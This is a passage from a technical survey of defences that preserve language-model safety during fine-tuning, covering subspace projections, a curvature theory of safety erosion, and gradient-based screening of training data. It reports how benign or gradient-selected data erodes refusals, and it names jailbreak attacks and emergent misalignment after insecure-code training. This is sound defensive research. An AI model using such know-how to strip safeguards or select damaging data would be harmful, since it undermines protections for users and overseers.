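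LSSF leaves the training alone and repairs the model afterwards. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, first make an unsafe copy of the aligned model by fine-tuning it on 500 harmful examples. Subtracting the copy from the original gives a safety vector, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. Adding the whole vector to a fine-tuned model, as an earlier method called RESTA does, restores refusals but also damages other abilities. LSSF therefore records each layer's outputs on 128 harmful prompts and their refusals, finds the main output directions with singular value decomposition, and adds only the part of the safety vector that lies along them:

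$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha P_r\,\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $P_r$ projects onto the $r$ strongest output directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair.

For a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model fine-tuned to classify AG News stories, LSSF raised the refusal rates on three sets of harmful questions from 4%, 49% and 12% to 100% on each. Its classification accuracy was 85% after the repair, compared with 86% before it and 69% with RESTA. Zhou and colleagues also trained the original Llama model on examples of jailbreaks. This training made it safer but cut its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3% to 20.0%. Adding only the projected part of that update to the original model gave the same safety scores and left BBH at 68.5%.

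They conclude that safety has a low-rank subspace isolated from general capabilities. That subspace may not be very small, since refusals approached 100% only when the method kept more than 80% of the entropy of the singular values, a measure that gives weak directions considerable influence. The main comparisons also test the projected vector against the full vector, but not against a scaled-down copy of the full vector or a random projection of the same rank.

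### Why some methods keep what others forbid

Safe LoRA and AsFT favour updates along their safety directions, whereas GuardSpace blocks changes associated with its own. This looks like a contradiction, but the methods use the word "safety" for different mathematical objects:

| Method | Source of the directions | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Aligned weights minus base weights | Keeps the part of the update along them, rescaled |
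| AsFT | The same difference | Penalises the rest of the update |
| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Stops the layer's response to them from changing |
| LSSF | Layer outputs on harmful prompts | Adds back a safety vector along them |
| SPF | Gradient of the loss on a refusal | Removes the conflicting part of the update |

A weight difference is a change that made the model safer, so moving the weights further in the same direction might be harmless. Activations and gradients show which directions the model's current behaviour depends on, and moving the wrong way along those could disrupt it. It is therefore consistent to allow the first kind of movement and prohibit the second.

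The problem with the first kind is that a subspace containing $V$ also contains $-V$. Subtracting $V$ from the aligned weights turns the chat model back into the base model, which undoes all of its safety training. This update lies entirely in the alignment subspace, so an exact projection would keep all of it and AsFT's penalty would be zero. A rule that allowed movement along $+V$ but not along $-V$ would avoid this problem.

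### Alignment directions and general learning

Ponkshe and colleagues studied five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each, they computed the alignment update $\Delta_A$, the aligned weights minus the base weights. They applied singular value decomposition to every matrix in it and collected the $k$ leading output directions in $U_k$. This gives two projections of any later fine-tuning update $\Delta_T$:

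$$\text{onto the subspace: } U_kU_k^\top\Delta_T, \qquad \text{away from it: } (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta_T.$$

The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, projected the finished updates, and added them back to the aligned weights. They measured usefulness by GSM8K accuracy and harmfulness by GPT-4o-mini's ratings, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests. One control used $k$ directions picked at random from those of the alignment update, and the other used $k$ directions from a random matrix.

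Neither harmful nor maths updates were concentrated in the alignment directions. The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to $k$, as it did for the random controls, whether the training data was useful or harmful. If the directions were specific to safety, only the harmful updates should have been concentrated in them.

The leading directions did have more effect on behaviour. The next table compares half of the directions from the alignment update with half from a random matrix. Each figure, calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores, is the percentage of the full update's effect that remained after projection.

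| Model | Maths gain, leading | Maths gain, random | Added harm, leading | Added harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57 | 43 | 69 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 27 | 49 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 14 | 44 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52 | 39 | 56 | 43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60 | 50 | 52 | 25 |

The leading directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did on every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are general learning directions, along which any update changes behaviour more, and that they amplify useful and harmful training equally. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less clear, because the advantage over random directions averages 12 percentage points for maths and 23 for harm. The maths figures are rough (a change of 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy shifts its figure in the table by 14 points), but the advantage is larger for harm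 on four models and about equal on Llama-3.2-1B.

This result is a problem for Safe LoRA and AsFT in particular, which keep an update close to the alignment directions and are meant to make it safer by doing so. Here, keeping those directions preserved more harm than keeping the same number of random ones.

#### Removing the directions from contaminated updates

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the opposite defence, which the table might suggest. They removed the leading directions to see whether harmfulness would fall more than usefulness, using a more realistic dataset of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. As they removed more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness declined together. Targeting the alignment subspace in this way reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but it reduced maths accuracy somewhat faster.

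The individual scores are harder to use, because the tables label them as projections onto the subspace while the text discusses them as projections away from it. Under either reading, with half of the directions left, Llama-2-7B kept 50% of its maths gain and 31% of the added harm, and a random matrix gave the same two figures. On Qwen2.5-7B, the alignment-based projection kept 14% of the maths gain and 45% of the added harm. The trade-off between safety and accuracy seems to vary more between models than Ponkshe and colleagues imply when they describe it as proportional.

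They checked whether the results came from a general loss of ability or from excessive refusal. On the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores barely changed under projection, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless questions. Projecting a single layer at a time didn't separate safety from learning either.

An alignment update contains much more than safety, so the researchers repeated the tests with two Llama base models that they fine-tuned only on safe answers. This was a weak substitute, because their safety-tuned Llama-2-7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model. Its update can't have contained much of what makes the chat model safe. They found the same pattern in a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained with DPO on safety preferences.

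#### Measuring the overlap between updates

Some other set of directions, outside the alignment update's leading ones, might still be specific to safety. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with each other using mode subspace overlap. For two updates, they take the fewest leading output directions that hold a chosen share of each one's squared length, say $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions, and put them in the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The overlap is

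$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. Random subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ in a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$, which is about 0.10 for subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap unusually strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates never had the highest overlap in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the main comparison, and the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the safety-tuned models.

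The researchers then applied the same measure to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: competition maths, harmful questions and toxic statements. Activations from the maths prompts overlapped with those from the harmful sets more than chance would predict. On some models, this overlap was greater than the overlap between the two harmful sets.

### How far the negative result reaches

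The title of Ponkshe and colleagues' paper is broader than their evidence. Mode subspace overlap compares only the directions that two sets span, and two sets can span the same directions yet be easy to tell apart. If every harmful prompt produced an activation of +1 along some axis and every harmless prompt produced −1, the overlap would be 1, but a classifier could separate them perfectly by sign. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a fixed model, as activation-steering experiments have shown, but they reject the stronger claim that such directions are exclusive to safety and remain valid as the weights change.

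For weights, the measure compares only the output directions of a layer's updates. Take two updates, $uv_1^\top$ and $uv_2^\top$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ perpendicular. Both change the output along $u$, so their overlap is 1, but they respond to different inputs and their inner product is 0. A model could learn maths through one and keep refusing through the other. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections also multiply the update on the output side, so they would treat both the same way.

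Methods that recompute gradients during training are further from what they tested. Removing 1% of the output directions from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix removes about 164,000 dimensions, which stay fixed as the model changes. SafeGrad removes one dimension from the entire model and chooses it again at every step. The finding that a large, fixed block isn't specific to safety doesn't show that SafeGrad will fail, and they didn't test SPF's low-rank gradient directions either. Springer and colleagues object to fixed subspaces for a separate reason, which is that curvature can bend training into directions it initially avoided.

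Safety can depend on a few directions in the weights that other abilities also need, so evidence that it is concentrated does not show that it is separate. Guo and colleagues found such concentration when they measured Fisher information in Llama. Among the top 64 directions in each block of weights, the strongest held 49% of the total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) appears to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues. It reports that safety training with LoRA produces updates nearly perpendicular to the model's own main directions, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But one of LoRA's two matrices usually starts random, and random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Training the same adapter on maths might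 give a similar figure, in which case the separation would come from LoRA rather than from safety training.

#### Defence results it leaves unexplained

Safe LoRA and AsFT could both work by shrinking updates, so their success is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. GuardSpace's results are harder to explain this way. Adding its projection to an otherwise identical run lowered the harmful score from 52.0% to 3.6%, but lowered accuracy only from 28.6% to 28.0%. If every direction mattered as much for useful learning as for harmful learning, accuracy should have fallen much further.

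The most likely explanation is that GuardSpace fixes how each layer responds to inputs like those in harmful prompts. The model then can't learn much from harmful examples, but it can still learn from maths problems because they also use other input directions. This requires harmful prompts to look different from the task, which is a weaker condition than safety having its own part of the weights. If so, GuardSpace should give less protection when the task resembles the harmful requests, for example in medicine or computer security.

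Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, provide more evidence that inputs matter. They tried to protect a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B by freezing the weights that most influence safety. Freezing 10% of the weights lowered the average attack success rate after task training from 53.8% to 34.0%, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4%. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rotates each layer's coordinates to line up with the main input directions in safety examples. Freezing 10% of the rotated weights lowered the rate to 14.7%. A weight's safety gradient tends to be large where its input is strong, so WSR-Tune probably preserves the response to the strongest inputs from harmful prompts, much as GuardSpace does. However, the comparison covers only safety, and a task may depend most on those same inputs.

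LSSF's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that safety and capability are inseparable. Like Ponkshe and colleagues' projections, LSSF works on the output side, yet the projected part of the jailbreak training update kept the safety gain without the 48-point loss on BBH. The reason may be that LSSF chooses its directions from the model's outputs on harmful prompts rather than from a weight difference. It is also possible that the full update was too large and that scaling it down would have worked just as well. *Safety Anchor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that any of these constraints would stop a determined attacker, because a network has so many redundant directions that harmful behaviour can return through those the defence left open. Testing GuardSpace and LSSF against subspaces of the same size taken from unrelated prompts, as Ponkshe and colleagues did with random directions,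 would show how much of the two methods' success depends on finding directions that matter for safety.

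## Why first-order protection can fail as training continues

Springer and colleagues argue that a task gradient can start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety and later turn towards them, because the loss surface is curved. This objection to fixed safety subspaces would apply even if safety had a subspace of its own. If they are right, harmless data could erode safety without any initial gradient conflict, and a defence that checks for conflict only at the start would miss it.

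### Curvature and the Fisher information matrix

The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the task loss and so describes its curvature. A small parameter update $\delta$ changes the task gradient from $g_T$ to about $g_T + H\delta$.

For safety, Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[s\,s^\top\right], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

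averaged over safety prompts and the model's own answers to them. Moving the weights by $\delta$ shifts the probabilities of those answers by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta$. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already answers safety prompts ideally, so any such shift is a loss of safety. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small move does the most damage, and together they span the sensitive subspace.

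In Springer and colleagues' null model of random updates, the expected damage from a move of length $r$ among $n$ weights is $r^2/(2n)$ times the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 20 eigenvalues of 1,000 and the rest are zero. A random move of length 1 then does about 0.000001 damage on average, while a move of the same length along a sensitive direction does 500. Springer and colleagues reject the null model because real updates follow the structure of the task and because $F$ changes as the weights move.

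### The Alignment Instability Condition

Their alternative rests on three properties of the starting weights, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all substantial, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of the task gradient inside the sensitive subspace has a length of at most $\varepsilon$.
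3. **Curvature coupling.** If $P$ projects onto the sensitive subspace, then $\|F^{1/2} P H g_T\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The vector $Hg_T$ describes how the training path bends. To see its effect, treat training as gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and let time $t$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights then move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g_T + \tfrac{t^2}{2} H g_T.$$

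Initial orthogonality keeps most of the drift's $t$ term out of the sensitive subspace. The $t^2$ term enters that subspace, where its length, weighted by $F^{1/2}$, is at least $\gamma t^2/2$. Safety loss is half the square of this weighted drift, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $\gamma^2 t^4/8$, a bound that increases 16-fold when training time doubles.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let $x$ be an ordinary weight and $y$ a safety-sensitive one, both starting at zero, with a task loss of $-x + xy$ and a safety loss of $4y^2$. The task gradient starts at (−1, 0), so at first training moves only $x$. But the gradient's $y$ component equals $x$, so as $x$ grows, training starts to push $y$ down. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$, $y$ is about $-t^2/2$, and the safety loss is about $t^4$, which is 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.0016 at $t = 0.2$.

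### The assumptions behind the quartic law

The law applies only during a limited stretch of training. Initial orthogonality allows a small leak that grows in proportion to $t$, so the bound is uninformative until $t$ exceeds about $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}/\gamma$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. The bound stops applying once higher-order terms matter, and the theorem doesn't give that time in a usable unit such as training steps.

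The assumption that the model is already optimal for safety also matters because it makes the safety gradient zero. In practice, aligned models still answer some harmful requests, so their safety gradient is usually nonzero, and early in training the first-order term $-t\,(g_S \cdot g_T)$ can outweigh all the other terms. That term can even make the model safer. The weaker version of the assumption that Springer and colleagues offer also requires a zero gradient.

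The proof also has a gap. The formula for safety loss has an error term proportional to the cube of the distance moved. Most of that distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The quartic rate may still hold. If the task gradient has no first-order effect on the model's safety answers, their KL divergence can't start growing faster than $t^4$. But the coefficient then depends on the curvature of the model's log-probabilities as well as on $\gamma$, and the two contributions can partly cancel.

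Most importantly, the theorem assumes, rather than derives, the coupling needed to explain the damage. A random $Hg_T$ would barely overlap with a small subspace, just as a random gradient would, so some property of real tasks must bend the training path towards the subspace that affects safety. Practical training also uses noisy batches and usually AdamW, which rescales updates and so changes both the initial direction and the bend.

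### What Springer and colleagues measured

Their experiments test parts of the theory but not its prediction about time. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and built a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. In each one, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was guaranteed because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The sharp decline within those 100 is still informative.

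They then fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
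| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness and that this confirms degradation is unavoidable. But harmfulness scores stayed at the original level in two of the Llama runs with LoRA.

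For each finished run, they also calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, from the total weight change $\Delta$ and the original Fisher matrix. With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while ordinary tasks scored much lower. However, the score did not pick out the gradient-selected Alpaca examples, and with LoRA it didn't clearly track harmfulness. GSM8K also complicates the result, because training on 100 of its maths problems made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad advice did.

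A high overlap score shows that the weights moved in sensitive directions, but it can't show when or why. They could have moved that way from the first step. Springer and colleagues didn't measure $\gamma$ or plot safety loss against training time, so the fourth power remains untested. They call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full Hessian, but $\gamma$ requires only the product $Hg_T$, which anyone can approximate from two task gradients:

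$$H g_T \approx \frac{g_T(\theta + \epsilon g_T) - g_T(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The root mean square of this vector's inner products with the gradients of 100 safety answers is nearly the same quantity as $\gamma$. It would take little more compute than the overlap score.

### Other evidence on curvature

Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals in one part of the final layer grew by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. They conclude that harmless training restores the fragility of the last steps between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

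This supports the claim that the geometry changes during training, but the sharper curvature could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues computed the matrix from gradients on fixed refusals instead of the model's own answers, and those gradients shrink as refusals become more likely. If a refusal token has probability $p$, its contribution to the matrix scales roughly with $(1-p)^2$, so raising $p$ from 90% to 99% lowers it a hundredfold even if nothing else about the model changes. Lowering $p$ from 99% to 96.7% raises it about elevenfold. Lost refusals wouldn't explain why the eigenvalues kept falling in the middle layers, however. Springer and colleagues' matrix has the same weakness because it was built from fixed safe answers.

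Reducing curvature is a better test of whether it causes protection to fail. Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which looks for weights where the task loss stays low under small disturbances. They applied it to models that had received 256 extra safety examples. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASAM cut the attack success rate from 72.4% to 18.7% after 100 Alpaca examples, but only from 69.4% to 52.1% after 5,000. On Llama, it cut the rate by about 8 percentage points in both cases. The Qwen result is what we would expect if curvature mattered early on and other damage accumulated later. On Llama, curvature seems to explain much less, or ASAM doesn't reduce the relevant kind.

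The damage was also easy to reverse. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. This is consistent with a small displacement along a few sensitive directions, but also with any explanation in which the model still detects harmful requests and has stopped refusing them.

When the training data includes harmful examples, defences can decay even without curvature, because those examples push the model directly towards harmful behaviour. *Safety Anchor* reports that harmful scores exceeded 30% under existing defences within ten passes over a dataset that was 10% harmful. In one test that limited how far the weights could move, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, while the distance from the original model stayed at about 0.9. The paper attributes this to the redundancy of the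 weights.

### Fixed directions and recomputed ones

Springer and colleagues say that existing defences address only the starting point of a changing problem, and that curvature steers training back into sensitive regions after a projection. Their theorem is about ordinary training whose gradient starts out perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, not training with a projection at every step. If every update is projected to be perpendicular to the subspace that was sensitive at the start, the sum of the updates is perpendicular to it too, so curvature in the task loss cannot move the weights along that subspace. This holds even if the projection's directions never change. In the two-weight model, blocking $y$ keeps the safety loss at zero permanently.

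Protecting fixed directions can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training. If the task loss is instead $-x$ and the safety loss is $4(y - x^2/2)^2$, $y is still the only sensitive direction at the start, but the safe settings now lie on a curve. Blocking updates along $y$ makes the model move in a straight line off that curve, and the safety loss is again $t^4$. Projecting each update away from the current safety gradient makes the model follow the curve. With a learning rate of 0.001, the safety loss at $t = 1$ is then at most a millionth, compared with 1 for the fixed projection. The model learns the task more slowly, though, with $x$ reaching 0.82 instead of 1.

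The argument therefore applies most directly to methods that measure gradients only once. Some evidence suggests that such gradients become outdated. Sun and colleagues lost their SimpleQA gain when they stopped refreshing the capability subspace, although that result concerns general ability, not safety. The argument applies less clearly to SafeGrad, which recomputes its safety gradient at every step and still had a harmful score of about 4% after some 1,000 steps in Yi and colleagues' tests. Springer and colleagues themselves exempt projections that continuously track the sensitive subspace. Recomputing can still fail, however, because the true safety gradient is tiny near a safety optimum, and an estimate from a small batch may be mostly noise.

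GuardSpace is cited as an example of these projections, but the curvature argument doesn't apply to its exact form, which guarantees that each layer's response to the chosen harmful prompts stays fixed however far the weights move.

Some researchers adjust their defences as the model changes. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) penalises changes in a model's activations on safe data and updates the penalty's weight on each direction every 50 steps. It describes these weights as Fisher information, but computes them from how active each direction is, which needn't match how strongly the output depends on that direction. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) repairs the model after training with second-order optimisation. It relies on geometry shared by the base and fine-tuned models, which would be hard to reconcile with rapid rotation of the sensitive directions.

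Controlling activations may also work where controlling gradients doesn't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Removing one subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient had no effect. Curvature could explain that failure, but so could redundancy, since different weight changes may have produced the same activations.

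To separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on harmless data with no projection, with fixed directions, and with the same number of directions recomputed at every step. Projecting the optimiser's final update would prevent AdamW from undoing the constraint. Every few steps, they would record the safety loss on held-out prompts and the Fisher-weighted drift inside both the original sensitive subspace and a newly estimated one. If safety degrades with fixed directions but not with recomputed ones, and the drift appears only in the new subspace, rotation is the likely cause. If it degrades at the same time with both, redundancy or an unrepresentative safety batch becomes more likely. The run without projection would test the quartic law, because a plot of safety loss against time on logarithmic axes should have a slope near 4 early on. Attack success rates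 can't test this law because a model refuses or complies depending on which answer is more probable, so a slow, steady loss of safety can look like a sudden collapse.

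## Screening benign training data by gradient similarity

A developer can also use gradients to choose training data rather than to edit updates. The developer scores every example before training, removes those whose gradients most resemble the gradients of harmful answers, and fine-tunes normally on the rest. This requires no change to the training code, and the developer can reuse the scores for several models. But the scores come from a single point in weight space, so Springer and colleagues' objection to measuring gradients only once also applies here.

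### How an example gets its score

Take a training example with gradient $g_i$, and let $g_H$ be the average gradient of the loss on a set of harmful answers. To first order, one step on that example lowers the loss on the harmful answers by

$$\eta\,(g_i \cdot g_H).$$

A positive inner product here suggests that training on the example would make the harmful answers more likely, unlike a positive inner product with a safety gradient, which was a good sign. Researchers call these estimates influence scores.

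He, Xia and Henderson (2024) introduced this way of finding harmless-looking examples that erode refusals in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They found that raw inner products favoured short answers, likely because training usually averages the loss over an answer's tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel out. If those gradients were unrelated, a 400-token answer would have a gradient only a tenth as long as that of a 4-token answer. The method therefore scales every gradient to length 1 before comparing them. The resulting score measures only direction and no longer estimates how much the loss will change, so an example with a tiny gradient can rank high even if training on it would do almost nothing.

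They made two other choices that turned out to matter. First, they compute the loss on only the first ten tokens of each answer, since those tokens usually show whether the model is refusing. Second, they compare each example with safe answers as well as harmful ones. If $\hat g_i$ is the rescaled gradient and $g_S$ is the average gradient on safe answers to the same harmful prompts, the score is

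$$s_i = \hat g_i \cdot g_H - \hat g_i \cdot g_S.$$

The subtraction removes whatever the harmful and safe gradients have in common. Suppose a model has one weight for compliance and one for writing style, with a harmful gradient of (1, 3) and a safety gradient of (−1, 3). An example that teaches only compliance, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.32 with the harmful gradient. An example that teaches only style, (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.95, so a filter based on harmful answers alone would remove it first. Subtracting the cosines with the safety gradient gives 0.63 for the compliance example and 0 for the style example, so the filter would remove the compliance example first, as it should.

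### Checking the ranking on Llama 2

He and colleagues tested the ranking by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on the 100 highest-scoring and the 100 lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca and Dolly. They built the score from ten harmful prompts, all about illegal activities. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of the 520 harmful test requests. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

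| Score based on | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| Harmful and safe answers | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

Random sets of 100 examples gave 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. Without the safe answers, the ranking failed on both datasets, and on Dolly it was reversed. With them, the highest-scoring examples did more damage than the lowest-scoring ones on both. For a filter, the low end of the ranking matters at least as much as the top, because the developer keeps that data. The 100 lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs, so the score seems better at finding risky examples than safe ones.

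The best-known figure from He and colleagues, an attack success rate of 71%, comes from a different method, representation matching. This method compares the model's final hidden state on each example with its hidden states on harmful answers, and needs no gradients. It did slightly better than the gradient method on Alpaca but worse on Dolly, where its top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 31.8%. On GSM8K the ranking was reversed, since the top 100 examples gave 18.3% and the bottom 100 gave 47.3%.

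The gradient score is sensitive to the number and topic of the harmful answers used to build it. In one comparison, using five harmful answers instead of ten lowered the rate for the top 100 Alpaca examples from 54.8% to 17.1%. With ten prompts about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 gave 40.2% and the bottom 100 gave 11.1%, hardly better than random examples. A developer who chose the wrong ten prompts could get a much weaker filter and might not notice.

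These experiments also don't test the filter as a developer would use it, by removing the risky examples and training on the rest. The closest test used GSM8K, where fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring problems gave an attack success rate of 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for 100 random problems. Accuracy was 19.2% with the lowest-scoring problems, 21.0% with the random ones and 18.4% without fine-tuning. He and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar, but the standard error on 500 test questions is nearly two percentage points, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring problems improved the model's maths.

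### Gradients for a million examples

Storing a full gradient for every example is impractical for a large dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, published a much cheaper method in October 2026. SimpleLoRIF is a stripped-down version of a method by Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, who traced models' predictions back to their training data for models of up to 70 billion parameters. SimpleLoRIF works as follows:

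1. For each token, the gradient of a linear layer is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. SimpleLoRIF multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix that shrinks it to 32 entries. Summing over tokens then gives a 32 × 32 matrix, and inner products between examples stay the same on average.
2. It keeps only the strongest rank-one pattern in that matrix, $u_\ell v_\ell^\top$ for layer $\ell$. This takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024.
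3. It scores the similarity of two examples by adding up $(u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$ over the layers.
4. It does all this only for the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early.

With these savings, Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compute the gradients.

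They chose the last four blocks by testing how well the gradients predicted which maths problems a model would learn to solve in training. Using only those blocks made the method about 92% faster, while using only two made the predictions noticeably worse. Because the test used maths problems, it doesn't show that the last four blocks are the best ones for safety, but Guo and colleagues provide some independent support. When they copied activations between a safe model and its fine-tuned version, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied.

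The original LoRIF also corrects for curvature by multiplying one gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian. Reddy and colleagues drop this correction, arguing that they only need to rank the examples. That reasoning is incomplete, because multiplying by a matrix can change the order of the scores as well as their size. They report no comparison with the correction left in.

### Tracing insecure code to harmful answers

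Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on programs with hidden security flaws, and collected harmful answers that each gave to questions unrelated to programming. Then they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure programs by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

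They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one, so chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, but it fell to 0.552 and 0.431 when they computed the gradients with the original models, before the insecure-code training. A developer screening data has only the original model, and on Mistral that screen would have removed slightly more secure programs than insecure ones. So the method may help investigate a model that has already gone wrong, but this experiment doesn't show that it could have prevented the problem.

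Even the high AUC has another possible explanation. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure programs and had written the harmful answers themselves, so they assigned both high probability, and that alone could make the gradients similar. Scoring the programs against harmless answers from the same models would test this, as would using insecure programs the models had never seen, but Reddy and colleagues report neither test.

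### SafeTulu

In their main experiment, Reddy and colleagues scored the examples in Tulu 3 against 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives: the full dataset, the dataset with a random 20% removed, a version filtered by an AI judge that rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, and a version filtered with He and colleagues' two-sided score.

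The table gives two attack success rates for each model. The first is for GCG, which optimises a string of characters appended to a harmful request. The second is for ActorBreaker, which starts with innocent questions and steers the conversation towards the harmful request over several turns.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
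| Random removal | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| AI judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| Two-sided gradient score | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in all eight columns. Many of the gaps are only two to four points, and each figure comes from three training runs, so the consistency is more convincing than any single comparison. The reduction of "up to 22%" in the abstract is the relative drop from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen. All of these models still failed often against ActorBreaker.

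The next table gives the average of six capability tests, followed by the rate at which each model refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

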